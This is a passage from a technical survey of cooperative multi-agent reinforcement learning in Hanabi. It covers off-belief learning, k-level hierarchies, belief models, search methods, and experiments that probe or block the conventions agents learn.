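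The assumption about the future gives the agent a reason to hint. An agent with a random $\pi_0$ learns nothing from its partner's choice of hint, but it expects the partner to make good use of the facts that hints reveal. If it points out both the colour and the rank of a playable card, the partner will recognise the card and play it. The agent can therefore learn to use hint tokens to inform its partner without any agreement about what hints mean.

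### The grounded belief

A player who uses only grounded information needs a belief that depends on observations but not on anyone's reasons for acting. Hu and colleagues define it as

$$\mathcal{B}_G(\tau \mid \tau^i) = \frac{P(\tau)\prod_t P(o^i_t \mid \tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} P(\tau')\prod_t P(o^i_t \mid \tau')}$$

where $o^i_t$ is what player $i$ observes at time $t$. The formula gives no weight to courses of the game that conflict with the observations and leaves the relative probabilities of the others as the shuffle set them.

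An ordinary Bayesian belief also multiplies in the probability that the partner would have taken each past action. If $\pi_0$ ignores private information, that probability is the same for every hand the player might hold, so it cancels, leaving only $\mathcal{B}_G$. Hu and colleagues conclude that, as $T$ approaches zero, OBL with such a $\pi_0$ yields an optimal grounded policy, which is the best way to play if everyone relies on grounded information and expects the others to do the same.

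In Hanabi the cancellation is not quite exact, because a random player must choose among legal actions and a hint must touch at least one card. If the receiver's five cards show only two colours and two ranks, the partner has 14 legal actions: five plays, five discards and four hints. If they show all five colours and all five ranks, there are 20. Each legal hint therefore has a probability of 1 in 14 in the first case and 1 in 20 in the second, so the hint is slight evidence for the less varied hand. Fukushima and colleagues simulated partners that hint in this way and found that played cards failed between 0.10 and 0.53 percentage points less often than the literal content of the hints predicted. This effect is too small to support a useful convention.

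### Why separate runs should agree

Hu and colleagues proved that for any starting policy and any temperature above zero, OBL has exactly one possible result. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. At the last decision, the value of each action depends only on the rules and on the belief $\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}$, which training never changes, so the values are fixed and the formula turns them into fixed probabilities. The decision before it depends on the same belief and on the last decision, so it is fixed too. Since histories only get longer and every game ends, the same reasoning extends back to the first turn. The temperature must be above zero so that the formula gives tied actions equal probability without a tie-breaking rule.

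Self-play has no such starting point. The best late action depends on how players chose their earlier actions, and the effect of an early action depends on how players respond later. In the cat-and-dog game, Alice switches the light on for a cat because Bob reads it as "cat", and Bob reads it that way because Alice switches it on for cats. The same reasoning would support the opposite code. OBL removes this circular dependence by fixing how Bob reads the light before Alice learns to use it.

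The proof assumes that players take turns. If two players choose A or B at once and score 1 point for matching, there is no past action to reinterpret, so OBL is the same as self-play and can settle on either option. Hu and colleagues suggest ordering the choices and hiding the first until both players have moved. The second player then assumes that the first followed $\pi_0$, which restores a unique result, although a different order may give a different policy.

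A unique policy can still score poorly. In the game with nine levers worth 1 point and one worth 0.9, the second player assumes that the first picked at random. Each 1-point lever is then worth 0.1 on average and the 0.9-point lever 0.09, so at a low temperature the second player picks at random among the nine 1-point levers. The first player can do no better than pick one of those nine too, and the pair averages about 0.11 points, compared with 0.9 for Other-Play.

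Two further theorems describe what happens when designers repeat the procedure. Let $J$ be the average self-play score and $t_{\max}$ the maximum number of turns. Then

$$J(\pi_1) \ge J(\pi_0) - \frac{t_{\max}T}{e}$$

so the score cannot fall by more than a small amount that vanishes with the temperature. With 80 turns and a temperature of 0.01, the limit is about 0.3 points. To prove this, Hu and colleagues replace $\pi_0$ with $\pi_1$ one turn at a time, starting from the last. At each replacement, $\pi_0$ really did make the earlier actions, so the player's belief is correct and choosing higher-valued actions cannot hurt. Only the randomness in the formula costs anything, at most $T/e$ per turn. And because separate runs should find the same policy, cross-play scores should improve at the same pace.

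If the procedure eventually returns the policy it started from, the assumption about the past has become true. Hu and colleagues proved that no player can then gain more than $t_{\max}T/e$, at any point in the game, by being the only one to change policy. They did not prove that repeating the procedure always leads to such a policy, or that such a policy is the best one available. Both light codes in the cat-and-dog game are also stable against a change by one player.

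### Training on imagined hands

In very small games, a program can calculate the values exactly by working backwards. Hanabi has too many histories for that. Another option is to let $\pi_0$ play until some turn, switch to $\pi_1$ and learn only from that turn. The belief would then be right automatically, but random players almost never reach the positions that good players do. Hu and colleagues therefore train a separate belief model and use it to imagine hands:

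1. They generate games with $\pi_0$ and train a recurrent network to predict a player's own hand from what that player has seen. It predicts the cards one at a time, from oldest to newest, and each prediction takes the earlier ones into account.
2. Two copies of the current $\pi_1$ play a real game. On each turn, the active player chooses an action.
3. The belief model samples a hand that the player might hold if $\pi_0$ had made all the past actions. The program swaps this hand for the real one and applies the chosen action. Since players cannot see their own cards, the player's history is the same in both versions.
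4. The partner, who sees the imagined hand, responds with the current $\pi_1$.
5. Training moves the player's estimate for the chosen action towards the rewards from both imagined moves plus the highest estimate for the player's next turn:

$$r'_t + r'_{t+1} + \max_a Q(a \mid \tau'_{t+2})$$

The real game continues with the real cards and serves only to supply histories. This belief model can represent dependence between cards, such as "exactly one of these two is playable", which BAD's factorised belief cannot. The agent's network has a memory that follows only the public part of the game, so the memory remains valid when the program changes a hand.

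Suppose the partner happens to hint green mostly for playable cards during training. In the real game, the hinted card is a green 2 and playing it would score. But the belief model was trained on random hints, so the card is a 2 in only 22% of its samples. In the other 78%, the imagined play fails and costs a life. The agent's estimate of the value of playing the card comes to reflect these odds, regardless of how often real plays would have succeeded. The partner gains nothing from choosing hints this way, so the convention never starts.

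Hu and colleagues remark that an ordinary Q-learning agent given grounded beliefs as an input would still develop conventions, and the beliefs would lose their meaning. Its learning targets would come from real hands, so if green hints tended to accompany playable cards, the network would learn to play on a belief of 22% when it came just after a green hint. SAD agents, for example, receive the V0 belief as an input and still average about 2.5 points with partners from other runs. OBL works because it changes the outcomes the agent learns from.

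### Why Alice removes the barrier

Cognitive hierarchies, a framework from behavioural game theory, also start from a random policy. A level-1 player chooses the best response to a random partner, and each higher level responds to a mixture of the levels below. In k-level reasoning, a common variant, each level responds only to the one directly below. Both versions assume the same policy for a partner's past and future actions, so a level-1 player expects its partner to keep acting randomly.

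This makes a large difference in the cat-and-dog game, where Alice can send a free light signal, lose 5 points by removing the barrier that hides the pet from Bob, or end the game for 1 point. Under OBL, a level-1 Bob treats the light as random. Guessing would then average 0 points, so he gives up for 0.5. But if Alice removes the barrier, he sees the pet and names it. A random Bob names the right pet, names the wrong one or gives up with equal probability, whatever he sees, so he averages 0.17 points before any deduction for removing the barrier.

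| Alice's action | Value with a level-1 OBL Bob | Value with a random Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Use the light | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Remove the barrier | 5 | −4.83 |
| End the game | 1 | 1 |

The OBL agents learned to remove the barrier and scored 5 points in self-play and cross-play. Level-1 agents in the cognitive hierarchy ended the game. Higher-level agents went straight to private light codes and scored +10 or −10, depending on which agents were paired.

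The definition alone does not imply that those higher levels fail. A Bob who has trained with random Alices has sometimes seen the pet and should have learned to name it, so an Alice who responded exactly to him would remove the barrier. But a small accidental imbalance in how a lower-level Alice uses the light is enough to break the symmetry between the codes and start one. Bob should start guessing from the light once he is more than 52.5% sure of its meaning, because his expected score then exceeds 0.5.

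Hu and colleagues found that separate OBL runs also began to diverge above level 1, although in theory each level has a unique policy. They attribute this to situations so rare that small errors grow from level to level. For example, if Alice nearly always removes the barrier, she rarely uses the light, so the next level has little data from which to learn what the light means.

### Four levels in Hanabi

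Hu and colleagues trained four levels of off-belief learning for Hanabi, with five runs of each, and tested them with three kinds of unfamiliar partner. Rank Bot is an Other-Play agent that hints a card's rank to ask its partner to play it, and Color Bot does the same with colour. If the red 1 and 2 are on the table and the partner has just drawn the red 3, Rank Bot hints "3" and Color Bot hints "red". The researchers trained Clone Bot, a human proxy, to predict players' moves in about 241,000 two-player games from the website Board Game Arena. It averages 21.01 points with a copy of itself.

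| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.29 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| OBL level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| OBL level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| OBL level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
| OBL level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

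Level 1 scores almost 21 points with virtually no conventions, and pairing it with partners from other runs makes practically no difference. It also does much better with Clone Bot than Other-Play does, although Other-Play has the higher self-play score. With this partner, avoiding inferences that might be wrong evidently helps more than knowing an efficient code.

Level 2 improves every score in the table. Above level 2, scores with Color Bot keep rising, but scores with Rank Bot fall from 15.99 to 14.46, a drop of a little over two standard errors if the runs are independent. The conventions that the higher levels have adopted suit a partner who uses colour hints better than one who uses rank hints. Gains with Clone Bot become small, and level 4 still scores more than 4 points below what Clone Bot gets with a copy of itself.

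Three-player games show a similar pattern. The average cross-play score with players from three different runs rises from 20.41 points at level 1 to 23.02 at level 4, compared with 17.36 for Other-Play. With Clone Bot, the best average is 14.09 at level 2, but the later levels are within half a point of it, differences too small to interpret.

Playing this way lowers self-play scores only slightly. An ordinary Q-learning agent with a shared value function averaged 24.27 points on the same training system, 0.17 more than level 4. Forkel and colleagues later built a PPO version of OBL that averaged 24.35 points in self-play and 24.30 in cross-play at level 6. Their high-entropy agents averaged slightly more in cross-play, 24.45. One high-entropy run took more than 40 hours on a single graphics card, compared with more than 240 for OBL. If the aim is only to make separate runs compatible, OBL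 is no longer the best choice. Its advantage is that a designer can say what its agents assume about earlier actions.

### How a convention grows from one level to the next

Hu and colleagues checked whether level 1 relies on grounded information by recording what players knew about each card they played. Players knew both colour and rank in more than 60% of plays, a much higher share than for any other agent in the comparison. In about 28% of plays they knew only the rank. The researchers found that these cards were safe whatever their colour, such as a 1 at the start of the game, or a 3 that could only be red or green when both of those stacks stood at 2.

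Level 1 agents also sometimes play a card they know nothing about. They do this because giving so many explicit hints leaves the team short of hint tokens, not because they share a secret convention. Late in the game, when a new card has a good chance of being useful and the team has lives to spare, risking one or two lives can be worthwhile. The agents stop doing this when only one life is left.

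At higher levels, players know less about the cards they play. When level 4 players have only partly identified a card, they know its colour about half the time and its rank the other half. Hu and colleagues found this closer to Clone Bot's play than the pattern at any other level. The convention gap, which compares how often cards would be expected to fail given only grounded information with how often they actually fail, also rises with each level.

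The conventions come from regularities in how level-1 agents give hints. To get a card played, a level-1 agent may need to reveal both the card's colour and rank. It starts with whichever gives its partner the better chance of having an identifiable playable card. The order therefore depends on the hand, even though level-1 agents do not use it as a signal. A belief model trained on their games learns this pattern, and the level-2 agent learns to use it.

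Suppose that in the green-card example a level-1 partner is twice as likely to give the green hint when the card is playable as when it isn't. The level-2 belief that the card is playable is then 4/11, or 36%, which is still too low to justify a play in most cases. But a green hint now encourages a play more than it did at level 1, so level-2 agents have a reason to use it more selectively. If they give the hint 90% of the time when the card is playable and 10% of the time when it isn't, the level-3 belief will be 72%. The actual rates in Hanabi vary with the position, but Hu and colleagues describe the same gradual reinforcement.

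Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, found that the share of plays immediately following a hint that names the played card's colour rises from 18% at level 1 to 40% at level 5, a further level in the released agents. They conclude that, to a first approximation, both partners have come to treat a colour hint as a sign that the card is playable. This also fits the rising scores with Color Bot and the falling scores with Rank Bot.

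### K-level reasoning with changing partners

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, k-level agents averaged only about 17 points after five levels. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) found that training the levels one after another caused much of the problem. When all five levels were trained at once, with each level receiving updated copies of its partner every 50 training steps, the cross-play score rose to 22.14 points. Training all five together took 24 hours, the same time that sequential training spent on a single level.

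Their comparison shows how a level can overfit to the one below. A sequentially trained level-5 agent averaged 22.77 points with the level-4 partner it had trained with, but 17.04 with level-4 partners from other runs. The share of games that ended in a third failed play rose from 0.4% to about 20%, though this varied widely between runs. In more than 90% of those games, the agent expected a positive score from the play that ended the game and a negative one from safe alternatives. With simultaneous training, the average score fell only from 23.47 to 23.16.

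A partner who is still learning acts more randomly and changes over time, so its actions are less reliable evidence about the cards. Cui and colleagues tested this explanation by training belief models on level-1 games. A model trained on the final policy had a prediction error of 1.58, compared with 1.70 for one trained on a range of earlier versions. When actions are less informative, the next level relies more on grounded information. A high entropy bonus may help for a similar reason, although it makes the agent itself more random instead of mixing old and new versions of a partner.

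Cui and colleagues also trained an agent as a best response to the whole k-level hierarchy. About three quarters of its partners came from levels 4 and 5.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Color Bot | With Rank Bot | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-level, trained in sequence | 16.97 | 17.17 | 14.80 | 12.36 | 13.03 |
| K-level, trained together | 22.29 | 22.14 | 17.21 | 15.90 | 15.86 |
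| Cognitive hierarchy, trained together | 21.65 | 21.42 | 14.13 | 15.12 | 14.59 |
| Best response to the k-level hierarchy | 23.40 | 23.29 | 17.62 | 17.01 | 16.59 |

The first three rows are for level 5. Hu and colleagues give the sequential agents' scores with Color Bot and Rank Bot the other way round, so those two figures are uncertain. Cui and colleagues call 16.59 the best result yet with Clone Bot, but they compare it with 16.00 for level 4 of OBL, whereas Hu and colleagues report 16.76. The two papers also give different sizes for the dataset used to train Clone Bot. On these figures, neither method clearly leads with Clone Bot, which imitates humans. OBL scores higher with Color Bot, and the best-response agent scores higher with Rank Bot.

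The benefit of OBL's assumption about the future is clearest at the lowest levels. A level-1 k-level agent averages about 4 points in self-play, compared with almost 21 for level 1 of OBL. Both ignore the reasons behind a partner's past actions, but the k-level agent has trained with a partner that acts at random regardless of the hints it receives, so it has little reason to give hints. The cognitive hierarchy has the same problem at higher levels because most of its partners still come from levels 1 and 2.

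### When the belief model meets unfamiliar games

OBL depends on its belief model being right in positions the model may never have seen. At level 1, the model learns from random games, which end early and score close to zero, but it then has to generate hands for the long games of an agent that scores 20. *Off-Team Learning* (Cui, Hu and colleagues) tested how much this matters in a two-life version of Hanabi, where random games are even shorter, by measuring how often the model produced a hand consistent with the hints.

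The Hanabi software normally rejects impossible hands. When Cui and colleagues removed this check, the original belief model produced a usable hand on only about 83% of turns during level 1 training. Their fix, off-team belief learning, kept the figure above 99.5%.

The repaired procedure takes a position from a game played by the new agent and has the belief model sample a hand. It then has the old policy, whose behaviour the belief is meant to describe, take one action from this imagined position, and trains the model on the outcome. The model therefore learns about each turn from its own samples for the previous turn, in positions the old policy would rarely reach by itself. Training the model directly on the new agent's games would reintroduce conventions, because the model would learn what the new agent's actions reveal.

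The cross-play scores in the two-life game were:

| Level | Original model, with check | Repaired model, with check | Original model, no check | Repaired model, no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.17 | 21.05 | 16.71 | 21.15 |
| 2 | 22.92 | 23.41 | 21.24 | 23.48 |
| 3 | 23.05 | 23.76 | 22.53 | 23.83 |

Cui and colleagues chose these conditions to make the problem worse, so the gains are larger than the repair would produce in the normal game. Still, poor beliefs evidently account for some of the disagreement between runs that should be identical. The repair is a heuristic, and Cui and colleagues note that it may fail if the old policy also behaves erratically in unfamiliar positions.

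A related change is to vary the agent's partners during training. OBL reinterprets past actions anyway, so the partner in the real game does not have to be a copy of the learner. Cui and colleagues let agents from neighbouring levels act as partners, which exposes the learner to more kinds of position. In ordinary three-life Hanabi, the cross-play score under the original method peaked at 24.10 points at level 3 and fell to 23.99 at level 5. With varied partners and a belief model trained on the same wider range of games, it rose to 24.30.

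They also tried the method with 3,200 recorded games of a future partner. The average score with Rank Bot rose from 14.47 to 15.66, and with Clone Bot from 16.19 to 16.64, though both gains are less than two standard errors. The agent itself made the third failed play 25% to 29% less often. It still interpreted Rank Bot's hints as if level 3 had given them, and any improvement came from practice in the positions that Rank Bot creates.

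Most of the games that ended this way involved a mistake by the other player. With the original method, Rank Bot made the last failed play in 77% of cases and Clone Bot in 89%. Some of these mistakes would have happened with any teammate. But OBL controls only what its own agents infer, so a partner with other habits can still misread their hints.

### Does the hierarchy model the partner?

Some of what the higher levels learn resembles reasoning about another mind. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a level-2 agent sees its partner pass up an apparently useful action and can infer that the partner probably knows something that makes the action less attractive. Training also accounts for the partner's separate point of view, since it calculates the partner's imagined response from the cards the partner would see.

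However, these calculations happen only during training. The finished agent is a network that estimates the value of actions, and it plays without the belief model. It may represent what its partner knows, or it may have learned which actions work when a certain interpretation of the past is correct. The scores are consistent with either possibility.

The interpretation is also the same for every partner. A level-2 agent reads all earlier actions as if level 1 had made them and expects level-2 actions from then on. No actual teammate acts this way, not even a copy of the agent, unless the two levels are identical. The interpretation is better understood as a standard way of reading actions, which designers choose because other players are likely to be compatible with it. A sensible standard can work well. Level 2 scores higher than level 1 when paired with each of the three unfamiliar bots,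 probably because most players tend to share useful facts and avoid wasteful moves, whatever their conventions.

The standard is still partly arbitrary. "Colour means playable" is a convention in Lewis's sense, because Rank Bot does just as well with other Rank Bots by using ranks. Separate OBL runs share the convention because they start from the same random policy and train for the same number of levels, and independent designers would have to agree on both. Wolski and colleagues found that Other-Play agents cooperated about as well across variants of the team's own code as within one variant, but they leave open whether the same holds for OBL. According to the uniqueness theorem, different implementations of OBL should be compatible, but the theorem applies to exact calculation, and the runs in the cat-and-dog game had already diverged at level 2.

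Starting from literal hints may also put some conventions out of reach. A level-1 agent chooses a hint for what it literally reveals, so the next level has little reason to connect it with a different card. Fukushima and Puphal found that people on the website hanab.live made 2.6% of their plays just after a colour hint that touched a different card, compared with 0.3% for the level-5 agent. They suggest that a hierarchy whose beliefs rest on a fixed base policy may be unable to express such hints, which include the finesse. Not all learning agents have this difficulty, since BAD's red and yellow hints are signals of this kind.

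OBL also has no means of revising its interpretation during a game. If a partner uses green hints as warnings, a level-4 agent that plays the hinted card and loses a life has good evidence that it misread the hint, but its training gives it no reason to read the next one differently. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people often adapt to one another within a single game, and even establish new conventions, and that agents will need fundamentally new methods to do the same. The agent that Cui and colleagues trained against the whole k-level hierarchy has somewhat more reason to adapt, since it met partners from several levels and could score better by working out which one it had. Cui and colleagues suggest that it adapts during play, but they measured only its scores.

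## Decoding beliefs from agents and blocking their conventions

An agent's score, even with an unfamiliar partner, does not show what its network represents, so researchers have looked for more direct evidence. They have measured what a game's history reveals about the hidden cards, given an agent an estimate of its partner's belief, and stopped agents from making the plays that their conventions call for.

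### Predicting a hidden hand

A belief model of the kind that off-belief learning uses can also help to measure what an agent's actions reveal. *Learned Belief Search* describes how to train one to predict a player's hand from games by a finished agent whose policy no longer changes. Training minimises

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log P(c_k \mid \tau^i, c_1, \dots, c_{k-1})$$

where $c_k$ is the true identity of the $k$-th card, $n$ is the number of cards in the hand and $\tau^i$ is what the player has observed. Dividing by $n$ gives the cross-entropy per card, which is lower for better predictions.

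This error is informative only when compared with that of a grounded baseline, which uses just the hints and card counts. If the model and the baseline both make full use of the rules, any advantage the model has must come from regularities in how the agent plays. Over 1,000 games, the model in *Learned Belief Search* did considerably better than a grounded belief. An exact belief calculated from the agent's policy did better still, especially late in the game, so the model missed some of what the partner's actions revealed.

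*A Fine-Tuning Approach to Belief State Modeling* (Sokota, Hu and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for agents that average about 24 points. In some of the games, players used search, simulating the results of several actions before choosing one. The fine-tuned model, explained below, continues training during the game.

| Whose view of the game | Grounded baseline | Belief model | Fine-tuned model |
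|---|---|---|---|
| An observer who sees neither hand; nobody searches | 2.08 | 1.67 | 1.58 |
| A player who searches; the partner does not | 1.73 | 1.52 | 1.39 |
| An observer who sees neither hand; both players search | 2.12 | 1.81 | 1.62 |

The games without search give the cleanest comparison, because both players follow the policy on which the model was trained. In these games, the model's cross-entropy is 20% below the baseline's. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, this is equivalent to reducing the uncertainty from 8 equally likely cards to 5.3.

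The 20% is a rough measure of what the agents' choices reveal. The baseline treats cards as independent and so misses some deductions from the rules, which exaggerates the contribution of conventions. The model is imperfect, as the gain from fine-tuning shows, which has the opposite effect. The figure also includes both arbitrary signals and habits that a newcomer could guess, as does the 40% reduction that Foerster and colleagues reported for the Bayesian action decoder (BAD).

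The more serious limitation is that a belief model takes the game's history as input, not the agent's memory. It shows what someone familiar with the policy could infer, but the agent may infer less. *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which the reinforcement learning signal was too weak for networks to learn to retain everything an accurate belief requires. A low prediction error is therefore evidence about the agent's behaviour, and only indirectly about its network.

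### Search with a known partner

SPARTA, the search method that improved the simplified action decoder (SAD), shows what an agent can gain from an exact belief. *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2019) starts from a policy that both players have agreed on, called the blueprint. In the simpler version, only one player searches, keeping a list of every hand it might hold, which can contain almost 10 million hands. Each time the partner acts, the program deletes the hands for which the blueprint would have chosen a different action.

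BAD updates its belief on the same principle, but SPARTA lists whole hands, so it keeps facts such as "exactly one of these two cards is playable", which BAD's belief loses. To choose an action, the player samples hands from the list and simulates the rest of the game after each possible action. It departs from the blueprint's action only if another action scores more than 0.05 points higher on average.

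| Blueprint | No search | One player searches | Both players search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot (hand-written) | 22.99 | 24.21 | 24.46 |
| Q-learning agent | 23.45 | 24.30 | 24.49 |
| SAD | 24.08 | 24.53 | 24.61 |

SAD's share of perfect games rose from 56.1% to 75.5% when both players used search. Lerer and colleagues proved that search cannot lower the expected score, except through sampling error, which shrinks as the number of simulated games grows.

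The proof assumes that the searching player knows the partner's policy exactly. Suppose a stranger repeats the red hint for a green 4, but the blueprint would do so only for a green 2. SPARTA then deletes the true hand, whereas BAD would leave it a small probability. A few more surprising actions could leave no hands on the list. Lerer and colleagues acknowledge that a model of another agent may be wrong in practice and leave that case to future work.

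Even two copies of the same program face this problem if they search independently, because a partner who searches no longer follows the blueprint. So in the version for two searching players, each repeats the other's search, using the same random numbers. Suppose Alice has searched and Bob wants to interpret her action. Bob can't see his own hand, but Alice can. For each hand he might hold, he works out what Alice would have believed about her own cards if she had seen that hand, and then which action her search would have chosen. He keeps only the hands that lead to the action she took.

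Bob's calculation includes a real partner belief, since it represents Alice's uncertainty separately from his own and accounts for the different cards she sees. But the calculation is correct only because Alice runs the same program, so Bob never has to learn how she chooses her moves. With SmartBot as the blueprint, a game took about 90 hours of processor time, compared with 2 hours when only one player searched. The scores don't isolate the effect of the partner belief, because the players also search on more turns in this version.

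*Learned Belief Search* replaces the list of hands with a belief model and stops each simulation after a set number of turns, using the agent's own value estimate for the rest. With one player searching, it raised a blueprint's average from 24.08 to 24.48 points and took 47 seconds a game, while SPARTA reached 24.52 and took 215 seconds. A much weaker blueprint went from 15.38 to 19.27, and to 19.53 with SPARTA. The belief model is accurate only for a partner who follows the blueprint. When both players searched independently, their average was 24.34, lower than when only one did, even though both started from the same blueprint and presumably departed from it on only some turns. A stranger with different conventions would depart from it far more often.

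Belief fine-tuning updates the belief model during play. On each turn, it samples hands from the previous belief, simulates one move with the players' current policies, and trains the model further on the results. Sokota and colleagues combined it with the search method from *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, which retrains the agent's policy during the game. The blueprint policy averaged 24.23 points without search. When both players searched, the average rose to 24.35 with the ordinary belief model, 24.58 with the fine-tuned one and 24.62 with exact beliefs. Without fine-tuning, the program greatly overestimated how much its search helped.

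Fine-tuning can therefore adjust a belief when the partner's policy changes in a known way. But the program needs that policy to simulate the partner's move, so it cannot use fine-tuning to discover a stranger's conventions.

### Belief models for unfamiliar partners

Muglich and colleagues tested whether a belief model can work for a partner whose policy it was not trained on. They used 13 SAD agents that averaged 23.97 points in self-play but only 6.26 in cross-play, so their conventions differed. They trained models on the games of one, six or twelve agents and tested them on agents left out of training. They did the same with 12 Other-Play agents, whose training discourages conventions that depend on colour labels.

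The models trained on several agents predicted a new agent's games almost as accurately as a model trained on that agent. One explanation is that a model can use the earlier part of a game to infer which conventions apply. If several cards hinted as green have turned out to be unplayable, for example, it could treat the next green hint as a warning. A player with such a model could revise its view of the partner's policy, which BAD and SAD cannot do. However, the new agents came from the same training methods as the others, so a model may have done well because it had been trained on similar agents. Muglich and colleagues suspect that a model predicts better if one of its training agents cooperates well with the new one.

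They also compared predicting each card's exact identity with predicting whether it was playable, discardable or neither. For SAD agents, models predicted a new agent's games better when that agent cooperated well with one of the training agents, and this pattern was clearer for playability than for identity. Muglich and colleagues conclude that SAD's conventions indicate how a card can be used more than what it is, whereas Other-Play agents do convey identities. The comparison uses correlations from two models of each kind, so it is only suggestive. The conclusion fits the earlier suggestion that SAD agents may link hints directly to actions.

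### The probe that would be needed

To find out what a network represents, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a fact from the network's activations. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations, so it has little capacity to compute the answer itself. None of the studies discussed here reports a probe of a Hanabi agent that separates the agent's belief about its own cards from its estimate of its teammate's belief. SAD's auxiliary task comes closest, but it trains the network to predict the agent's own cards, so it cannot show what the network would have represented without that training.

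A probe for partner beliefs should predict the partner's own estimate of its cards, which a belief model could compute from the partner's observations. The agent can see its partner's cards, so a probe that recovers their identities doesn't show that the agent represents the partner's beliefs. The most useful positions are those where the partner is probably wrong, such as when the hinted green card is a 4 but the partner gives it a 72% chance of being playable.

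A successful probe could still be misleading, because the partner's estimate depends largely on hints and discards, which the agent also receives as input. The network may store only these facts, and the probe may combine them into an estimate that the agent never uses. Researchers would therefore need to show that the probe does better than one trained on the game record alone. They would then need to alter the activity the probe identifies and see whether the agent changes its hints. If the altered activity corresponds to a partner who is already sure that the green card is a 2, the agent should no longer use a hint token to say so. Its estimate of its own cards should stay the same.

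The network's design affects where researchers should look for beliefs. In the agent from *Learned Belief Search*, the recurrent memory receives only public information, and the partner's hand enters through a separate part of the network. Anything in the memory about the partner's cards must therefore be an estimate from public events, like BAD's public belief. To find a belief about a particular partner, researchers would also need an agent that had played with partners who had each of the two hinting habits from the first section. After the same green hint, a probe should find an estimate near 72% for a partner who hints green mostly for playable cards and near 3% for one who hints green as a warning.

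### Giving an agent an estimate of its partner's belief

*Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi* takes the opposite approach and builds an estimate of the partner's beliefs into the agent. On each turn, the agent calculates two probability distributions. The first is over its own hand, based on the hints it has received and the cards it can see. The second estimates what the partner believes about the partner's own hand. To calculate the second, the agent assumes its own hand is the most likely one, treats those cards as visible to the partner, and returns the partner's real cards to the pool of unseen cards.

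Suppose the agent knows from hints that one of its own cards is the yellow 5, and the partner knows only that one of the partner's cards is a 5. The agent can see that the partner's card is the blue 5. It can also infer that the partner sees the yellow 5 and, if no other 5s are visible, gives each of the other four colours a 25% chance. The agent's estimate of the partner's belief therefore differs from what the agent itself knows. The estimate is less reliable when the agent is unsure of its own cards, because it treats a guess about them as certain. A version that averaged over sampled hands was too noisy with few samples and led to low scores.

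Both distributions replace part of the agent's usual input. The partner belief also supplies an extra reward during training. With one partner, it is

$$r_t = \sum_{k} \Big[ W\big(C_t[k], \hat b_t[k]\big) - W\big(C_{t+1}[k], \hat b_{t+1}[k]\big) \Big]$$

where $C_t[k]$ is the partner's $k$-th card, $\hat b_t[k]$ is the estimate of the partner's belief about it, and $W$ measures how far that belief is from certainty about the true card. The agent earns this reward when the estimated belief moves closer to the truth, so it gets credit for an informative hint before anyone has played the card. A weight of 2 worked best, and scores fell sharply at weights above 10. The likely reason, according to *Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi*, is that agents then used up their tokens on revealing each other's hands and neglected to build the stacks.

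The agents trained with the same algorithm as Rainbow and for the same 100 million steps. Their average scores were:

| Agent | Two players | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 20.64 | 18.71 | 18.00 | 15.26 |
| With own-hand belief | 21.55 | 19.78 | 17.40 | 18.87 |
| With own-hand and partner beliefs | 21.43 | 19.76 | 19.13 | 18.49 |

Adding the partner belief as an input improved on the baseline only when combined with the hint reward. In two-player games, agents with just the own-hand belief did equally well, and the partner belief had a clear advantage only in the four-player game. Even that advantage could be partly due to chance, because the standard errors reflect variation between games and not between training runs.

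Partner beliefs may still be useful in Hanabi despite the lack of a gain. The agent calculates the partner belief from information it already has, so a network could learn to do the same if it helped. The hint reward shows that such a belief can help in training by measuring whether a hint was informative.

The estimate also leaves out conventions. It uses only hints and card counts, so in the green-card example the agent assumes that the partner sees a 22% chance of a playable card. If the partner reads the hint by the 90-and-10 rule, the partner's estimate is 72%. The agent's explicit partner belief is therefore accurate only for partners who take hints literally. Ignoring conventions could help with strangers, who may not share any, but the reported scores all come from self-play.

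### Blocking the response to a colour hint

Fukushima and Puphal investigated what agents rely on by blocking some of their actions. They used a level 5 agent from off-belief learning, which often plays a card immediately after its partner hints the card's colour. Based only on the hint's literal information, such plays should fail 41.1% of the time, but only 0.8% do. Whenever the agent was about to make a play of the chosen kind, the researchers made that action illegal, and the agent took its next best action. They didn't retrain the network, and every version played the same 1,000 decks, so they could compare scores deck by deck.

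Blocking any frequent play disrupts the game, so a drop in score does not by itself show that a convention matters. As a control for some of the experiments, Fukushima and Puphal also blocked plays at random, at the same rate as the plays of interest. Any further drop in score beyond that from random blocking measures how much the convention contributed to the score. To check this control, they blocked three kinds of play that hardly depend on conventions, such as plays of cards whose colour and rank were both known. The resulting drops in score were within about 0.1 points of those from random blocking.

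| Blocked plays | Change in score | Change beyond random blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate plays after a colour hint | −2.03 | not reported |
| All plays of cards known only by colour | −5.77 | not reported |
| Largest single category | −0.39 | −0.12 |
| Eight largest categories together | −1.84 | −0.81 |

Blocking both players' immediate responses to colour hints lowered the average score from 24.10 to 22.07 points, but mostly delayed plays rather than preventing them. The share of plays involving cards hinted earlier in the game rose from 34% to 66%, and these plays failed no more often than before. The agent evidently retained the hint's information and used it on a later turn, so the hint's meaning does not depend on an automatic reaction to the partner's last action.

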